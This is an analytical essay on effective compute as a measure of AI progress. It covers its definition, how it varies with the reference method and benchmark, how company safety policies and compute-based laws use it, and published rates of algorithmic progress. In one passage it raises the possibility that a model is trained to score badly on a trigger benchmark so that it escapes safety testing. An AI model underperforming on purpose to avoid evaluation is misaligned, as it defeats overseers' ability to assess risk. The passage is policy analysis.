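Forecasters and AI companies use effective compute to put models built in very different ways on one scale. Its definition doesn't specify the reference method or the measure of performance. Whether the unit is sound depends on what the number means once someone has chosen both.

### Reading the reference curve backwards

Suppose that researchers train the reference method at many sizes and fit a curve R(C), the score it reaches with training compute C. Another model, built by any method, has the score s. Its effective compute E is the amount of compute at which the reference method reaches that score:

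E = R⁻¹(s).

On a chart, this means starting at the model's score on the vertical axis, going across to the reference curve and then down to the compute axis. *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance* (Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto, 2024) uses Meta's Llama 2 family as the reference. It summarises the benchmark results of public models and converts them into the compute a Llama 2 model would need for the same results. The method works even for GPT-4, whose training compute OpenAI has not published.

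The formula for effective compute, E, does not include the new model's training compute. If OpenAI had used twice as much compute to reach the same score, E would stay the same and only the compute-equivalent gain (E divided by the compute used) would halve. Multiplying a model's compute by a gain measured on that same model therefore gives E again. In practice, analysts often take the gain from another source, such as a yearly average or a small experiment. The product then equals E only if that gain also holds for the model being assessed.

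Because the reference curve rises with compute, a model with a higher score always has higher effective compute. The unit therefore ranks models in exactly the same order, and it adds no evidence beyond the score about which of two models is better.

The distance between two models in effective compute depends on the slope of the reference curve. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* gives GPT-4 a capability of 1.60 and GPT-5 2.65. On the paper's scale, capability rises by k when the natural logarithm of compute rises by 1, so the ratio between the two models' effective compute is e^(1.05/k). The table shows this ratio for each of the paper's three estimates of k, which come from different generations of Llama models.

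| Reference family | k | GPT-5's effective compute relative to GPT-4's |
|---|---|---|
| LLaMA | 0.18 | 340 times |
| LLaMA 2 | 0.20 | 190 times |
| LLaMA 3.1 | 0.12 | 6,300 times |

The two models and their scores are the same in every row.

Where the reference curve flattens, the unit breaks down. Take an invented reference method whose loss levels off at 2.0:

L = 2.0 + 100 × C^(−0.1).

A fall in loss from 2.45 to 2.41 multiplies effective compute by 2.5. An equal fall from 2.05 to 2.01 multiplies it by almost 10 million, from 10³³ to 10⁴⁰ FLOP. A model with a loss of 1.99 has no effective compute, because no amount of compute would get the reference method to that loss. Thomas Larsen, a co-author of the forecast *AI 2027*, similarly objects that if LSTMs levelled off on some test, the switch to transformers could count as a millionfold improvement even if the actual difference in capability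 was small.

METR (2026), a research organisation that tests what AI systems can do, describes the same limit for spending on running a model. The spending needed for a fixed score is finite only if the model can reach that score. One efficiency figure would be enough if each generation of models needed the same fraction of the previous generation's spending at every score. But METR cites a study by McFadyen and colleagues in which newer models improved mainly by completing more kinds of task, and more reliably, rather than by doing the same tasks more cheaply. If better training methods work similarly, an old reference method will be least informative about the newest models.

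### What one multiplier per model assumes

Reading a curve backwards requires only the curve and a score. The common shortcut gives each model a single multiplier and treats the product as a general measure of capability. That rests on five premises:

- Everyone who uses the number means the same reference method.
- The capability curves of the reference method and the newer method are parallel, so the gain is the same at every scale.
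- The gain is about the same on every task that matters.
- The gains from separate improvements multiply.
- The count of training compute includes everything that contributed to the model's performance.

### Which method has the budget

If two capability curves aren't parallel, as in the earlier example of a tilted curve, the measured gain depends on whether you scale up the old method to match the new one or scale down the new one to match the old. In *Challenges around definitions of algorithmic progress*, Ho (2024) noted that people often confuse these two gains and that there was little experimental evidence on how much they differ.

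Gundlach and colleagues later fitted curves to LSTMs and modern transformers, so an estimate is possible for this pair of methods. The table uses their published constants and their figure of 1.3 × 10²² FLOP for notable models in 2023.

| Method with 1.3 × 10²² FLOP | Reducible loss it reaches | Compute the other method needs | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| LSTM | 1.31 | 3.6 × 10¹⁹ FLOP (transformer) | about 360 |
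| Transformer | 0.76 | 4.7 × 10²⁵ FLOP (LSTM) | about 3,600 |

Scaling up the old method gives a gain ten times as large as scaling down the new one. With LSTMs as the reference, the transformer's effective compute is 4.7 × 10²⁵ FLOP. Measuring the gain at the LSTM's budget and multiplying by 360 would give 4.7 × 10²⁴, a tenth of the right answer. Both curves are extrapolated far beyond the experiments, so the exact figures are unreliable, but any two curves with slopes this different will produce this kind of discrepancy.

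A single multiplier is easier to defend when the methods are more similar. Gundlach and colleagues found almost the same slope for a modern transformer and for their reconstruction of the 2017 design. On those two curves, the gain is about 2.0 whether the budget of 1.3 × 10²² FLOP goes to the modern design or the 2017 one. So over a few years of ordinary refinements, the curves may be close enough to parallel for a single multiplier to work.

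### Two rates of progress for the same models

Growth in compute alone can raise the measured gain over LSTMs by about 63% a year. Gundlach and colleagues illustrate this with a series of mixture-of-experts transformers that share one design, each trained with 4.1 times as much compute as the previous year's model. Compared with dense transformers, the same models have an assumed gain that stays at 2, so its growth rate is 0%.

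The next table works through such a series from the published constants.

| Year | Training compute (FLOP) | Effective compute in dense-transformer FLOP | Gain over dense transformers | Effective compute in LSTM FLOP | Gain over LSTMs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.3 × 10²² | 2.6 × 10²² | 2 | 1.2 × 10²⁶ | 9,400 |
| 1 | 5.3 × 10²² | 1.1 × 10²³ | 2 | 8.7 × 10²⁶ | 16,000 |
| 2 | 2.2 × 10²³ | 4.4 × 10²³ | 2 | 6.2 × 10²⁷ | 28,000 |
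| 3 | 9.0 × 10²³ | 1.8 × 10²⁴ | 2 | 4.4 × 10²⁸ | 49,000 |

Effective compute grows about fourfold a year when measured in dense-transformer FLOP and sevenfold when measured in LSTM FLOP. The gain over LSTMs grows by 73% a year in this table, which assumes that the transformer's compute rises 4.1-fold each year. If the LSTM's compute rose at that rate instead, the gain would grow by 48% a year, so even the growth rate depends on which model's compute is assumed to rise 4.1-fold. Gundlach and colleagues' figure of 63% lies between the two.

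Each rate is correct for its own reference method. The LSTM figures measure how far behind someone still using 2016 methods would fall. A developer already training transformers gains nothing as that gap widens, because its own methods have not improved. Gundlach and colleagues conclude that even someone certain of rapid future progress relative to a fixed old algorithm can't infer any progress relative to current models.

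The 0% is a simplification, because Forethought cites evidence that the mixture-of-experts advantage grows with scale. If it grows by 15% to 25% per tenfold increase in compute, as given earlier, the gain over dense transformers would rise by about 9% to 15% a year, which is still much lower than the rate against LSTMs.

### Tasks on which the gains disagree

The choice of performance measure matters as much as the choice of reference method. Ho's essay on definitions gives the example of context length, the amount of text a model can process at once. Context lengths grew slowly for a decade until around 2022, then shot up after the invention of FlashAttention, a faster way to compute attention. Loss on standard tests fell fairly steadily over the same period, so the two measures give different pictures of the pace of progress.

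Larsen raises a harder case, a future system that reasons better than earlier models but recalls fewer facts. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a model trained with the reference method on 10²⁴ FLOP scores 50% on both a reasoning test and a knowledge test, and that each tenfold increase in compute adds 10 percentage points to both scores. A new model trained with the same compute scores 75% on reasoning and 40% on knowledge.

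| Measure | New model's score | Effective compute (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|
| Reasoning test | 75% | 3.2 × 10²⁶ |
| Knowledge test | 40% | 1.0 × 10²³ |
| Average with equal weights | 57.5% | 5.6 × 10²⁴ |
| Average with reasoning weighted three to one | 66.25% | 4.2 × 10²⁵ |

Depending on the test, the model is either hundreds of times better than its compute suggests or ten times worse. Averaging the two tests hides this difference but doesn't resolve it. A reference model with 5.6 × 10²⁴ FLOP would score 57.5% on both, so it would be much worse at reasoning than the new model and much better at recalling facts. The weight given to each test can also be arbitrary. Ho and colleagues acknowledge that splitting one of the benchmarks in their capability scale into two similar halves would effectively double its weight.

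Real models have so far been less lopsided. Ruan and colleagues collected the results of 77 models from 21 families on tests of knowledge, common sense, mathematics, programming and other skills. They looked for a few underlying abilities that could explain the differences between models. One general ability accounted for nearly 80% of the variation. A second, which emphasised mathematics and code, and a third, which mainly reflected programming, brought the total to about 97%.

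In their formula, a model's abilities follow

S = θ × log C + ν,

where S, θ and ν are each a list of numbers, one for each ability. The values of θ are the rates at which a family gains each ability from compute, and the values of ν are its starting levels. One multiplier can convert between two families only if they gain every ability at the same rate and the newer family's lead in each is worth the same amount of compute. The large general ability makes this a tolerable approximation for many pairs of models, but families trained mostly on code are an obvious exception.

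Ho and colleagues found a similar pattern in newer models. On benchmarks with more than 40 results, their single capability number explained 81% of the variation in scores on average. But on SWE-bench Verified, a set of real programming problems, Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored higher than predicted and Gemini 2.0 Flash scored lower. On GeoBench, which includes images, Gemini models did better than predicted and several Claude models did worse. A single number therefore summarises general-purpose models reasonably well, but it is a poor summary of models whose developers have focused on particular skills.

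The mix of tests also changes over time. Lewis (2026), in *General capability*, observes that many benchmarks introduced since 2024 test mathematics, coding and multi-step reasoning, the strengths of the reasoning models that appeared at about the same time. In Epoch AI's index, the newer benchmarks also separate models about 1.5 times as sharply as older ones. Lewis suggests this may explain part of the apparent acceleration in AI capabilities in 2024, but calls his evidence far from conclusive. If he is right, effective compute calculated from such an index meant something slightly different in 2023 than it does now.

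### Combining gains and counting compute

An improvement that helps one design and not another has no single gain to multiply with the gains from other improvements. The optimizer Adam saves compute in transformers, but Gundlach and colleagues note that most of the best LSTMs used other optimizers. It is unclear whether Adam's gain should count as part of the transformer's advantage over the LSTM. Multiplying gains can also overstate the total, as it did in Gundlach and colleagues' test of four changes to the transformer. Researchers can avoid multiplying by comparing the complete new method with the complete old one, but then they can't say how much each change contributed.

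Leaving out part of a model's compute, such as the compute of a larger model it was distilled from, overstates its gain but doesn't change E, because the distilled model does perform as well as a reference model with compute E. Applying the same gain to the developer's next leading model is a mistake, because there is no stronger model to distill it from. For this reason, Ho writes in his essay for Epoch AI that the definition of effective compute breaks down somewhat for distilled models.

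Compute used for answering poses a different problem because it changes the score and therefore E. METR cites AlphaCode, a 2022 model that writes programs. It solved close to 0% of its test problems with one attempt each, over 15% with 1,000 attempts and over 30% with a million. The same trained model therefore has at least three values of effective compute. Testers can compare models at a fixed cost per task, or at the point where further spending hardly raises the score, though METR notes that scores don't always level off.

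### Models trained on more data than is optimal

Effective compute is ambiguous when a small model is trained on extra text, as is common, even if the design and data exactly match those of the reference method.

Take a model with 8 billion parameters trained on 15 trillion tokens, or nearly 1,900 tokens per parameter. The loss formula that Hoffmann and colleagues fitted, with constants as Gundlach and colleagues quote them, is

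L = 1.69 + 406.4 / N^0.34 + 410.7 / D^0.28.

The table compares the small model with two others that divide their compute in the best way according to this formula.

| Model | Parameters | Tokens | Training compute (FLOP) | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small model with extra data | 8 billion | 15 trillion | 7.2 × 10²³ | 1.949 |
| Best split, same compute | 36 billion | 3.4 trillion | 7.2 × 10²³ | 1.923 |
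| Best split, same loss | 26 billion | 2.3 trillion | 3.6 × 10²³ | 1.949 |

If the reference method uses the best split, reading its curve backwards from a loss of 1.949 gives the small model an effective compute of 3.6 × 10²³ FLOP, half of what its developer spent. Multiplying the compute spent by the efficiency gain gives 7.2 × 10²³ FLOP, because the design is the same as the reference and the gain is therefore 1. The results differ because reading backwards measures how well the finished model performs, while multiplying measures the quality of the design and data regardless of how the developer divided the compute.

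The two answers differ more as the developer adds data. According to the formula, no amount of text can bring an 8-billion-parameter model below a loss of about 1.865, which the best split reaches with 4.7 × 10²⁴ FLOP. The small model's effective compute would therefore never exceed 4.7 × 10²⁴ FLOP, however much compute the developer used to train it.

However, the extra training compute can save compute when the model is used. The 26-billion-parameter model has the same loss but needs more than three times as much compute to process each token. After users have run about 10 trillion tokens through the small model, it has used less compute in total, including training, than the larger model would have. Effective compute is still a sound measure of the small model's performance if whoever reports it states how the reference method divides its compute, but it is a poor measure of whether the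 developer used its compute well.

### Larsen's case for benchmark scores

Larsen's main complaint is that people who use effective compute seldom specify a date, scale or benchmark, and he finds the same omissions in AI companies' safety policies. When people do name a measure, it is often the loss in predicting text. Asking a model to reason step by step, or giving it software for working through long tasks, doesn't improve that loss but can greatly improve the model's practical work.

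Larsen would usually drop effective compute and use benchmark scores directly. Instead of running thorough safety tests after every doubling of effective compute, a company could run them after every 5% improvement on a simple benchmark. This costs little, and he expects it to be more robust to changes in how developers build models. The company would still know which model is better, because effective compute ranks models in the same order as the benchmark score.

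The weakness of this proposal is that a 5% gain can represent very different amounts of progress. Lizka (2026), in *AI benchmarking has a Y-axis problem*, argues that most benchmark scores lack natural units, so comparing slopes or doing other calculations with them reveals little about AI progress. Ho and colleagues relate capability to benchmark scores with an S-shaped curve. On a benchmark of standard steepness, and with their average k of 0.168, a rise from 50% to 55% is equivalent to multiplying compute by 3.3, while a rise from 90% to 95% is equivalent to multiplying it by 85.

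Those figures depend on the assumed shape of the curve. Lewis points out that a straight line with a floor and a ceiling fits the same benchmark data about as well as the S-shape, and that each explains roughly 87% of the variation. On a straight line, the two rises would correspond to the same amount of compute. He concludes that benchmark results can usually put models in order but can't measure the distances between them. Effective compute isn't a scale of capability either. A new method that matches an older model with a tenth of the compute is ten times as efficient, but it wouldn't necessarily produce a model ten times as capable if it were given all the compute the older model used.

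Larsen himself raises the objection that companies can manipulate benchmark scores more easily than compute. A company could train a model to do badly on the chosen benchmark and so avoid the safety tests. He replies that companies could manipulate effective compute in the same way because it also depends on a benchmark. When E is inferred from a benchmark score, a lower score gives a lower E, so his reply holds for effective compute in the strict sense.

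This doesn't hold for actual training compute, which a company can't reduce by making a model fail a test. When a reader suggested using actual compute instead, Larsen answered that a major algorithmic improvement could leave two models with the same compute and very different capabilities. Multiplying actual compute by a gain fixed in advance would be a compromise that is harder to manipulate, but it would depend on all five premises.

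Ho warns in an essay for Epoch AI that developers can also tune models to score well on benchmarks without a matching improvement in real use, which would make software progress look faster than it is. He suspects the effect is modest, because models do generalise to some extent.

Larsen has the better argument about how to decide when to test an existing model. A score is clearer than effective compute and contains all the information about the model that the conversion uses. But estimating how much compute a known method would need to reach the same score also requires a reference curve.

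### How regularly capability rises with compute

Effective compute is useful only if capability rises fairly regularly with training compute, and so far it has. On the scale that Ho and colleagues built without any information about compute, capability rises roughly in a straight line with the logarithm of compute. Ruan and colleagues found the same pattern for general ability within individual model families. A straight line explained more than 90% of the variation in each family, even BLOOM, trained on text in many languages, and StarCoder, trained mainly on code.

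If equal ratios of compute bring equal steps in capability, the logarithm of effective compute is the capability scale in other units, with the same strengths and faults. Ho and colleagues' scale merits some confidence because it explains 85% of the variation in the logarithm of a quite different measure, METR's time horizon (the length of task, in human working time, that a model completes half the time). Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* also uses this logarithm, because it puts time horizons on an approximately linear scale.

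The slope of this relationship varies between model families, as the comparison of GPT-4 and GPT-5 showed. Denain (2025), in *Accuracy increases with estimated training compute*, also notes that his trends leave out many of the best models, such as OpenAI's o1, because Epoch AI has no estimate of their compute. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) reports that Ruan and colleagues' approach, which predicts performance from other benchmark results, is more accurate than predictions from compute or the number of parameters.

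That approach needs a finished model to test, whereas a compute curve can be used before training begins. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) describes how Meta did this for its largest Llama 3 model. Meta trained smaller models with between 6 × 10¹⁸ and 10²² FLOP and extended the trend to 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP. The extrapolated optimum at that budget was 402 billion parameters trained on 16.55 trillion tokens. The researchers then predicted how much probability the large model would assign to correct benchmark answers, and converted that into a test score with a second curve, fitted partly to older Llama 2 models. The predicted score was only slightly below the finished model's. Extrapolation over more than three orders of magnitude can therefore work when one team controls the method and measures the curve carefully.

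### Comparisons with a stated baseline

Claims about efficiency are most reliable when researchers change one thing and keep everything else fixed. *Open-sci-ref-0.02* (2025) provides public reference models for this purpose. The models differ in training dataset but share the same architecture, tokenizer, training recipe, tests and way of counting compute. A difference between two of them at the same compute therefore comes from the data. The best one, trained on a trillion tokens of the filtered web dataset Nemotron-CC-HQ, performed about as well as another developer's model, SmolLM2-1.7B, and used much less estimated compute.

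The project also shows how an unsuitable baseline can mislead. The small model EuroLLM-1.7B performed worse than several reference models that had used less compute. This weakness could explain part of the steep slope between it and a larger model in the same family, which might otherwise be mistaken for a sign that the training method scales unusually well. A reference curve makes the weakness visible, but the developers caution that their results are not full scaling laws, which would require many more measurements close to the best split between parameters and data.

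## Effective compute in company safety policies and compute limits

From 2023, three leading AI developers used effective compute to decide when to test their models for dangerous abilities. OpenAI planned a new round of tests whenever effective compute had grown twofold, Anthropic whenever it had grown fourfold, and Google DeepMind whenever it had grown sixfold. Anthropic allowed about a month for a full round, so it made sense to repeat the tests only when a model had become notably stronger. A count of operations alone would not have reflected improvements that came from better methods.

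### How each company defined the trigger

Anthropic's first policy, from September 2023, defined effective compute as "roughly the amount of compute it would have taken to train ..." without later improvements in technique (quoted in Larsen). The company suggested tracking it through measures such as loss on a test set. Larsen objects that the definition doesn't specify the baseline techniques or the scale of the comparison, and gives no rule for post-training that leaves the loss unchanged.

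Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) kept the fourfold trigger and defined it more fully. A K-fold increase meant that a pretrained model had improved on relevant tasks by as much as "scaling up the baseline model's training compute by a factor of K" would achieve. Anthropic planned to measure this on a weighted mix of datasets in areas such as coding and science, but published no weights, named no baseline method, and called the measurement an open research question. It had no way to convert fine-tuning (further training of a pretrained model) or better prompting into the same unit, so it counted those in calendar time and required new tests after six months.

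Anthropic also used the unit to limit which models it could train. If a model needed stronger security than the company had in place, it promised not to train another model of comparable or greater capability, which it defined as "1x or more in Effective Compute".

OpenAI's version was the least specific. *On OpenAI's Preparedness Framework* quotes the company's 2023 promise to evaluate its leading models "including at every 2x effective compute increase during training runs". Major algorithmic breakthroughs would also trigger an evaluation. According to Larsen, OpenAI didn't define effective compute, which left the reference method, the measure and the scale unspecified.

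Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework*, first published in May 2024, described effective compute as a performance measure that uses scaling laws to combine "model size, dataset size, algorithmic progress, and compute into a single metric". It gave no formula, test set or reference method for calculating it. Google DeepMind aimed to run its tests "every 6x in effective compute" and after every three months of progress in fine-tuning. *DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework is weak and unambitious* pointed out that this schedule was an aim and not a commitment.

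Google DeepMind estimated that a sixfold increase in effective compute corresponds to a model 2 to 2.5 times as large. This fits the usual advice to increase parameters and data by the same factor, because the square root of 6 is about 2.4. But the estimate assumes that the whole increase comes from compute. If better methods supply a factor of 3, compute only has to double, and the model grows by a factor of about 1.4.

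### One model, different answers

OpenAI's reasoning model o1 is an example of why the missing details mattered. Suppose a developer had last run its full tests on GPT-4o and then built o1 from it. Epoch AI, in an article written with members of Google DeepMind's policy team, estimates that the reasoning training probably used less than 10% as much compute as pretraining. Yet the score on GPQA Diamond, a set of science questions, rose from 48% to 77%.

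The table applies the three triggers under three readings of effective compute. It uses Ho and Berg's central estimate of a tenfold gain from reasoning and assumes that training and longer answers contributed equally to that gain, as they found for Anthropic's models.

| What counts as performance | o1's effective compute relative to GPT-4o's | Tests due at 2x? | Tests due at 4x? | Tests due at 6x? |
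|---|---|---|---|---|
| Results of the pretrained model alone | about 1 | No | No | No |
| Benchmark scores with answers as short as GPT-4o's | about 3 | Yes | No | No |
| Benchmark scores with full-length answers | about 10 | Yes | Yes | Yes |

Version 2.2 of Anthropic's policy supports both the top and the bottom row. Its main text required tests when a model did notably better "on automated tests in risk-relevant domains", which suggests testing the finished model. But the footnote defining the unit referred to a pretrained model, and on that reading nothing had changed.

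The time limits would have covered part of this gap. OpenAI released the first version of o1 four months after GPT-4o, which is long enough to trigger Google DeepMind's three-month rule but not Anthropic's six-month rule. OpenAI did test o1 for dangerous capabilities before releasing it. The ambiguity matters most when a company is in a hurry and can choose the interpretation that requires less work.

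### What replaced the multiples

Anthropic's first policy also called for a safety margin, so that a model that passed the tests would stay below the danger level even if its effective compute grew sixfold. In October 2024, Anthropic acknowledged that it had not designed its tests in one domain to establish that margin, because it couldn't predict such margins with confidence using its techniques. It had relied on observation and rough predictions instead.

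Anthropic rewrote the policy in February 2026 and dropped the fourfold trigger. Under its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), current as of December 2026, the company publishes a report on the risks of its models every three to six months, and a separate analysis when it releases a model it judges "significantly more capable" than those it has already analysed. The policy sets no numerical threshold for that judgement.

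The change is harder to identify at the other two companies. Version 2.0 of Google DeepMind's framework sets an alert threshold that should warn of a dangerous capability before the next round of tests, and allows more frequent tests if progress speeds up. The company described broader assessments built on these tests in Google DeepMind (2025), and added a new class of capability levels to track in April 2026. OpenAI revised its framework in April 2025, and its *Updating our Preparedness Framework* describes automated tests that the company can run at scale and reports on whether a model has crossed a risk threshold.

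A fixed schedule is easier to follow than a multiple of effective compute, but it doesn't adjust to the pace of progress. If effective compute grows ninefold a year, it quadruples in about seven and a half months, so reports every six months are slightly more frequent than under the old fourfold trigger. If it grows 81-fold a year, it quadruples in less than four months and grows ninefold between reports. Anthropic would then depend on its own judgement of what counts as significantly more capable. That judgement can take into account better post-training, which effective compute measured poorly, but outsiders can't easily check it.

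### A threshold for the rate of progress

The growth rates of 9 and 81 come from Anthropic's current policy, which still uses effective compute to explain a different threshold. The company wants to detect when AI systems begin to speed up AI research dramatically. One test is whether AI capabilities are improving at double the previous rate, plausibly because of automated research. In Anthropic's example, compute and algorithmic efficiency each normally improve threefold a year, so effective compute grows ninefold. At double the rate, two years of progress would happen in one, and effective compute would grow 81-fold (9 × 9).

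If compute still grows only threefold in a year, algorithms have to improve 27-fold instead of threefold, three times the old rate on a logarithmic scale. Cotra (2026) similarly estimates in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that algorithmic progress would have to be about 2.5 to 3 times as fast.

People read such definitions differently even when they include a worked example. In April 2026 Anthropic clarified that it meant double the progress, not double the productivity of its researchers. In July it added that the threshold isn't met if AI merely keeps progress steady while other sources of progress slow down. METR's *Forecasting the Impacts of AI R&D Acceleration* (2025) defined a threefold acceleration by the growth of effective compute, but still found signs that some forecasters had understood it differently.

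In practice, the evidence comes from Anthropic's internal version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. Cotra reports METR's finding that this index rose about twice as fast in the year to October 2026 as in the year before. That corresponds to squaring the yearly growth factor of effective compute only if the index rises linearly with the logarithm of effective compute. Outsiders can check little of this because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative for its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Much of that evidence also had several plausible interpretations.

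On 10 November 2026, Anthropic told US securities regulators that it had met the threshold. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) explains that the company based this on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models. A day earlier, it had judged, with some uncertainty, that its newest released model did not meet the threshold. The two statements are consistent because the policy counts expected as well as observed progress. One consequence of meeting the threshold is that if a risk report covers models past it and Anthropic redacts the report heavily, the policy requires an outside reviewer with access to the full text.

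### Legal thresholds that count operations

Laws mostly set their thresholds in actual compute. The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ FLOP. California's SB 53 covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, counting later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, and places its heaviest duties on developers with annual revenue above $500 million. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, uses the same compute and revenue thresholds.

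According to Epoch AI, compute is practical for regulators because developers decide roughly how much to use before training begins, auditors can check it afterwards, and the figures are comparable between companies. A law based on effective compute would have to name a reference method and a test, and someone would have to measure how the reference method performs at a scale where nobody has used it. Regulators can't predict exactly what a model will be able to do from a count of operations, but they can use the count to pick out models that deserve a closer look.

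OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which covers its legal duties, depends on the compute thresholds in law, but the company's own safety policy, the Preparedness Framework, does not.

Software progress changes what a fixed compute threshold covers. If efficiency triples each year, developers could match a 10²⁵ FLOP model two years later using about 1.1 × 10²⁴ FLOP, far below the EU's threshold. The largest training runs are also growing, so more models exceed the threshold. Legislators should therefore lower it over time if they want to cover a fixed level of capability, or raise it if they want to cover only the leading developers.

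Epoch AI suggests that periodic updates to compute thresholds would be enough if better pretraining algorithms were the only change. The European Commission can amend its threshold as algorithms and hardware improve, and can designate models below it. California's Department of Technology must recommend updates to the state law's definitions every year. But the right size for an update depends on how fast algorithms improve, which is uncertain. Over five years, a 3-fold improvement each year would justify lowering a capability threshold 243-fold, while a 1.9-fold improvement each year would justify lowering it only about 25-fold.

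Changes in how developers train models are harder to correct for. When legislators drafted the AI Act, pretraining took 90% to 99% of training compute. Since then, compute for reasoning training has grown roughly tenfold every three to five months, by Epoch AI's estimate, and adds more capability per operation. Suppose a developer pretrains a model with 8 × 10²⁵ FLOP and adds 10% for reasoning training. The total of 8.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP is below California's threshold, even if the model performs as well as an ordinary one trained with several times that threshold.

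Some compute isn't counted toward compute limits. Epoch AI notes that rules typically count the compute used to train a distilled model but not the compute used to train its teacher. The AI Act counts compute used to generate synthetic data, but the 2023 US executive order, since revoked, did not. Neither clearly covers the models that grade answers during reinforcement learning. Tools such as web search can make a model more capable after training without adding to its training compute.

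Regulators could give reasoning training more weight than pretraining. But they would then need an exchange rate between the two, which depends on the task and on the quality of the pretrained model, so the weighted measure would have the same problems as effective compute. Epoch AI recommends research into better compute measures, but also suggests combining them with benchmarks and expert testing, or regulating companies and uses of AI as well as models. California's revenue test already bases regulation on the company to some extent.

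### How long a cap on training runs would last

Some proposals would forbid training runs above a certain size. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, which Forethought discusses, recommends a cap of 10²⁴ FLOP. It would also restrict research on algorithms, on the assumption that the compute needed for a given capability falls by a factor of three each year.

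Under that assumption, a capability that takes 10²⁶ FLOP today would fit under the cap in 4.2 years. Forethought argues that efficiency would grow more slowly than 3 times a year under a cap, because much of the past gain came from methods that work better in larger training runs. Using an early version of Gundlach and colleagues' reconstruction, it estimates that efficiency at a fixed 10¹⁸ FLOP doubled about every 13 months. At that rate, the same capability would take 7.2 years to fit under the cap. Most of the progress at 10¹⁸ FLOP came from the switch to transformers, so without another invention of that size, the cap might stay effective for much longer, which would weaken the case for restricting research.

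However, the 13-month estimate is for pretraining loss in runs a million times smaller than the cap. Forethought found no comparable measurements for reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers. It thinks efficiency gains in reinforcement learning probably depend on scale too, because a model has to succeed sometimes before training can reward success, but it calls the question deeply uncertain.

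A cap would also give researchers a reason to refine methods that suit smaller runs, such as data filtering. Developers could still run many experiments below the limit, use more compute to generate each answer, or distil models trained before the cap began. A slow historical rate of progress at fixed compute is a reason to expect a cap to last longer than the usual estimate implies, but these responses make it unsafe to leave research out of the agreement on that basis.

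### Letting compute grow while holding back algorithms

*AI 2040* proposes roughly the opposite policy. Training runs would grow from about 10²⁶ FLOP now to 10³² in 2035, while governments slowed algorithmic progress. Forethought doubts that this would work if the important improvements depend on scale, because larger runs make a better method easier to notice. It argues that if nobody had invented the transformer, even a badly built one would now beat an LSTM by so much that researchers could hardly miss it.

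The strength of this argument depends on how quickly the gains grow. If a new method's gain grew as fast as the transformer's gain over the LSTM, a twofold gain at 10²⁶ FLOP would become nearly 100-fold at 10³² FLOP. If it grew only as fast as the estimates for mixture-of-experts models, it would become about 5- to 8-fold. That is still a large saving in compute, but a skilled team might miss the method at first, especially if it needed careful tuning.

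Only developers with access to very large runs could see the full gain, so governments that supervised them might be able to control which methods the developers used. But Forethought expects larger runs to make new kinds of improvement possible, including some that would have seemed useless at today's scale. Governments couldn't list those methods in advance, so they would have to supervise the experiments.

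## Using past rates of progress as base rates

Forecasts of how long a cap on training runs would last, and of how long a smaller developer would need to match a leading model, depend on the assumed yearly rate of software progress. A base rate is a past rate used as the starting point of a forecast. Published rates for language models run from about 1.35 to 60 times a year. Some of that spread reflects real disagreement, but the studies also cover different years, measure different things and answer different questions.

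### Totals, dates and yearly rates

Some of the differences are only arithmetic. Ho and colleagues' 22,000-fold gain covers the nine years from 2014 to 2023, an average of 3.0 times a year. Gundlach and colleagues assign the same gain to the eleven years from 2012 to 2023, which lowers the average to 2.5 times a year. However, they also quote 2.83 times a year, the factor for an eight-month halving time, which would give a gain of about 93,000-fold over eleven years. Their own reconstruction averages 2.1 times a year over the same period, so it is closer to the figure they wanted to explain than their comparison suggests.

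The choice of start date affects the rate just as much. An early version of the reconstruction put the total gain by 2025 at a little over 20,000 times. In his essay for Epoch AI, Ho converts this to 2.23 times a year. Forethought counts the same gain from 2017 and gets a doubling about every seven months, or 3.3 times a year. Both rates come from the same experiments and differ only in how many years before the transformer they include.

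Cunningham and colleagues write that algorithmic progress cut the training time needed to reach GPT-2's loss by a factor of 700 between 2019 and 2026, or a factor of about 2.5 a year. They cite no source for the figure, and training time also falls when chips get faster. If the 700-fold cut includes seven years of hardware gains at the pace of Moore's law, about 11-fold, then algorithmic progress accounts for the other 62-fold, or a factor of 1.8 a year.

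### The published rates

Two newer estimates are based on what models can do rather than on their loss. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (Whitfill, Snodin and Becker, 2025) uses METR's time horizon, which is based on task length. Aaron Scher's estimate for MIRI, 16 to 60 times a year, uses an average of ten benchmarks compiled by the testing firm Artificial Analysis.

For a comparison outside machine learning, Ho and colleagues summarise two studies of linear programming. This is a method for finding the best plan within fixed limits, such as the cheapest delivery schedule. Bixby found that linear programming software became more than 1,000 times faster between 1988 and 1995. Koch and colleagues found a 9-fold gain between about 2001 and 2020, excluding gains from faster hardware.

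The ranges in the table are the studies' own, and they do not all express the same degree of confidence.

| Estimate | Period | Scale | Measure | Method | Gain per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hernandez and Brown | 2012–2019 | AlexNet's level | Image accuracy | Threshold | 1.7 |
| Erdil and Besiroglu | 2012 to about 2021 | Published image models | Image accuracy | Fitted formula | 2.5 |
| Ho and colleagues, 2024 | 2012–2023 | Mostly 4 × 10¹⁷ to 10²² FLOP | Loss | Fitted formula | 2.7 (1.5 to 64) |
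| Ho and colleagues, 2025 | Up to 2025 | Leading models | 38 benchmarks | Slopes within model families | 6 (1 to 50) |
| Gundlach and colleagues, large runs | 2012–2023 | 1.3 × 10²² FLOP | Loss | Small experiments, extrapolated | 2.1 (1.8 to 2.6) |
| Gundlach and colleagues, small runs | About ten years | 10¹⁶ FLOP | Loss | Small experiments and published results | 1.35 |
| Forethought | 2017–2025 | 10¹⁸ FLOP | Loss | Early version of the same reconstruction | 1.9 |
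| Experiment with old and new data and recipes | 2019–2025 | 10¹⁷ to 10¹⁹ FLOP | Ten benchmarks | Retraining | 1.6 |
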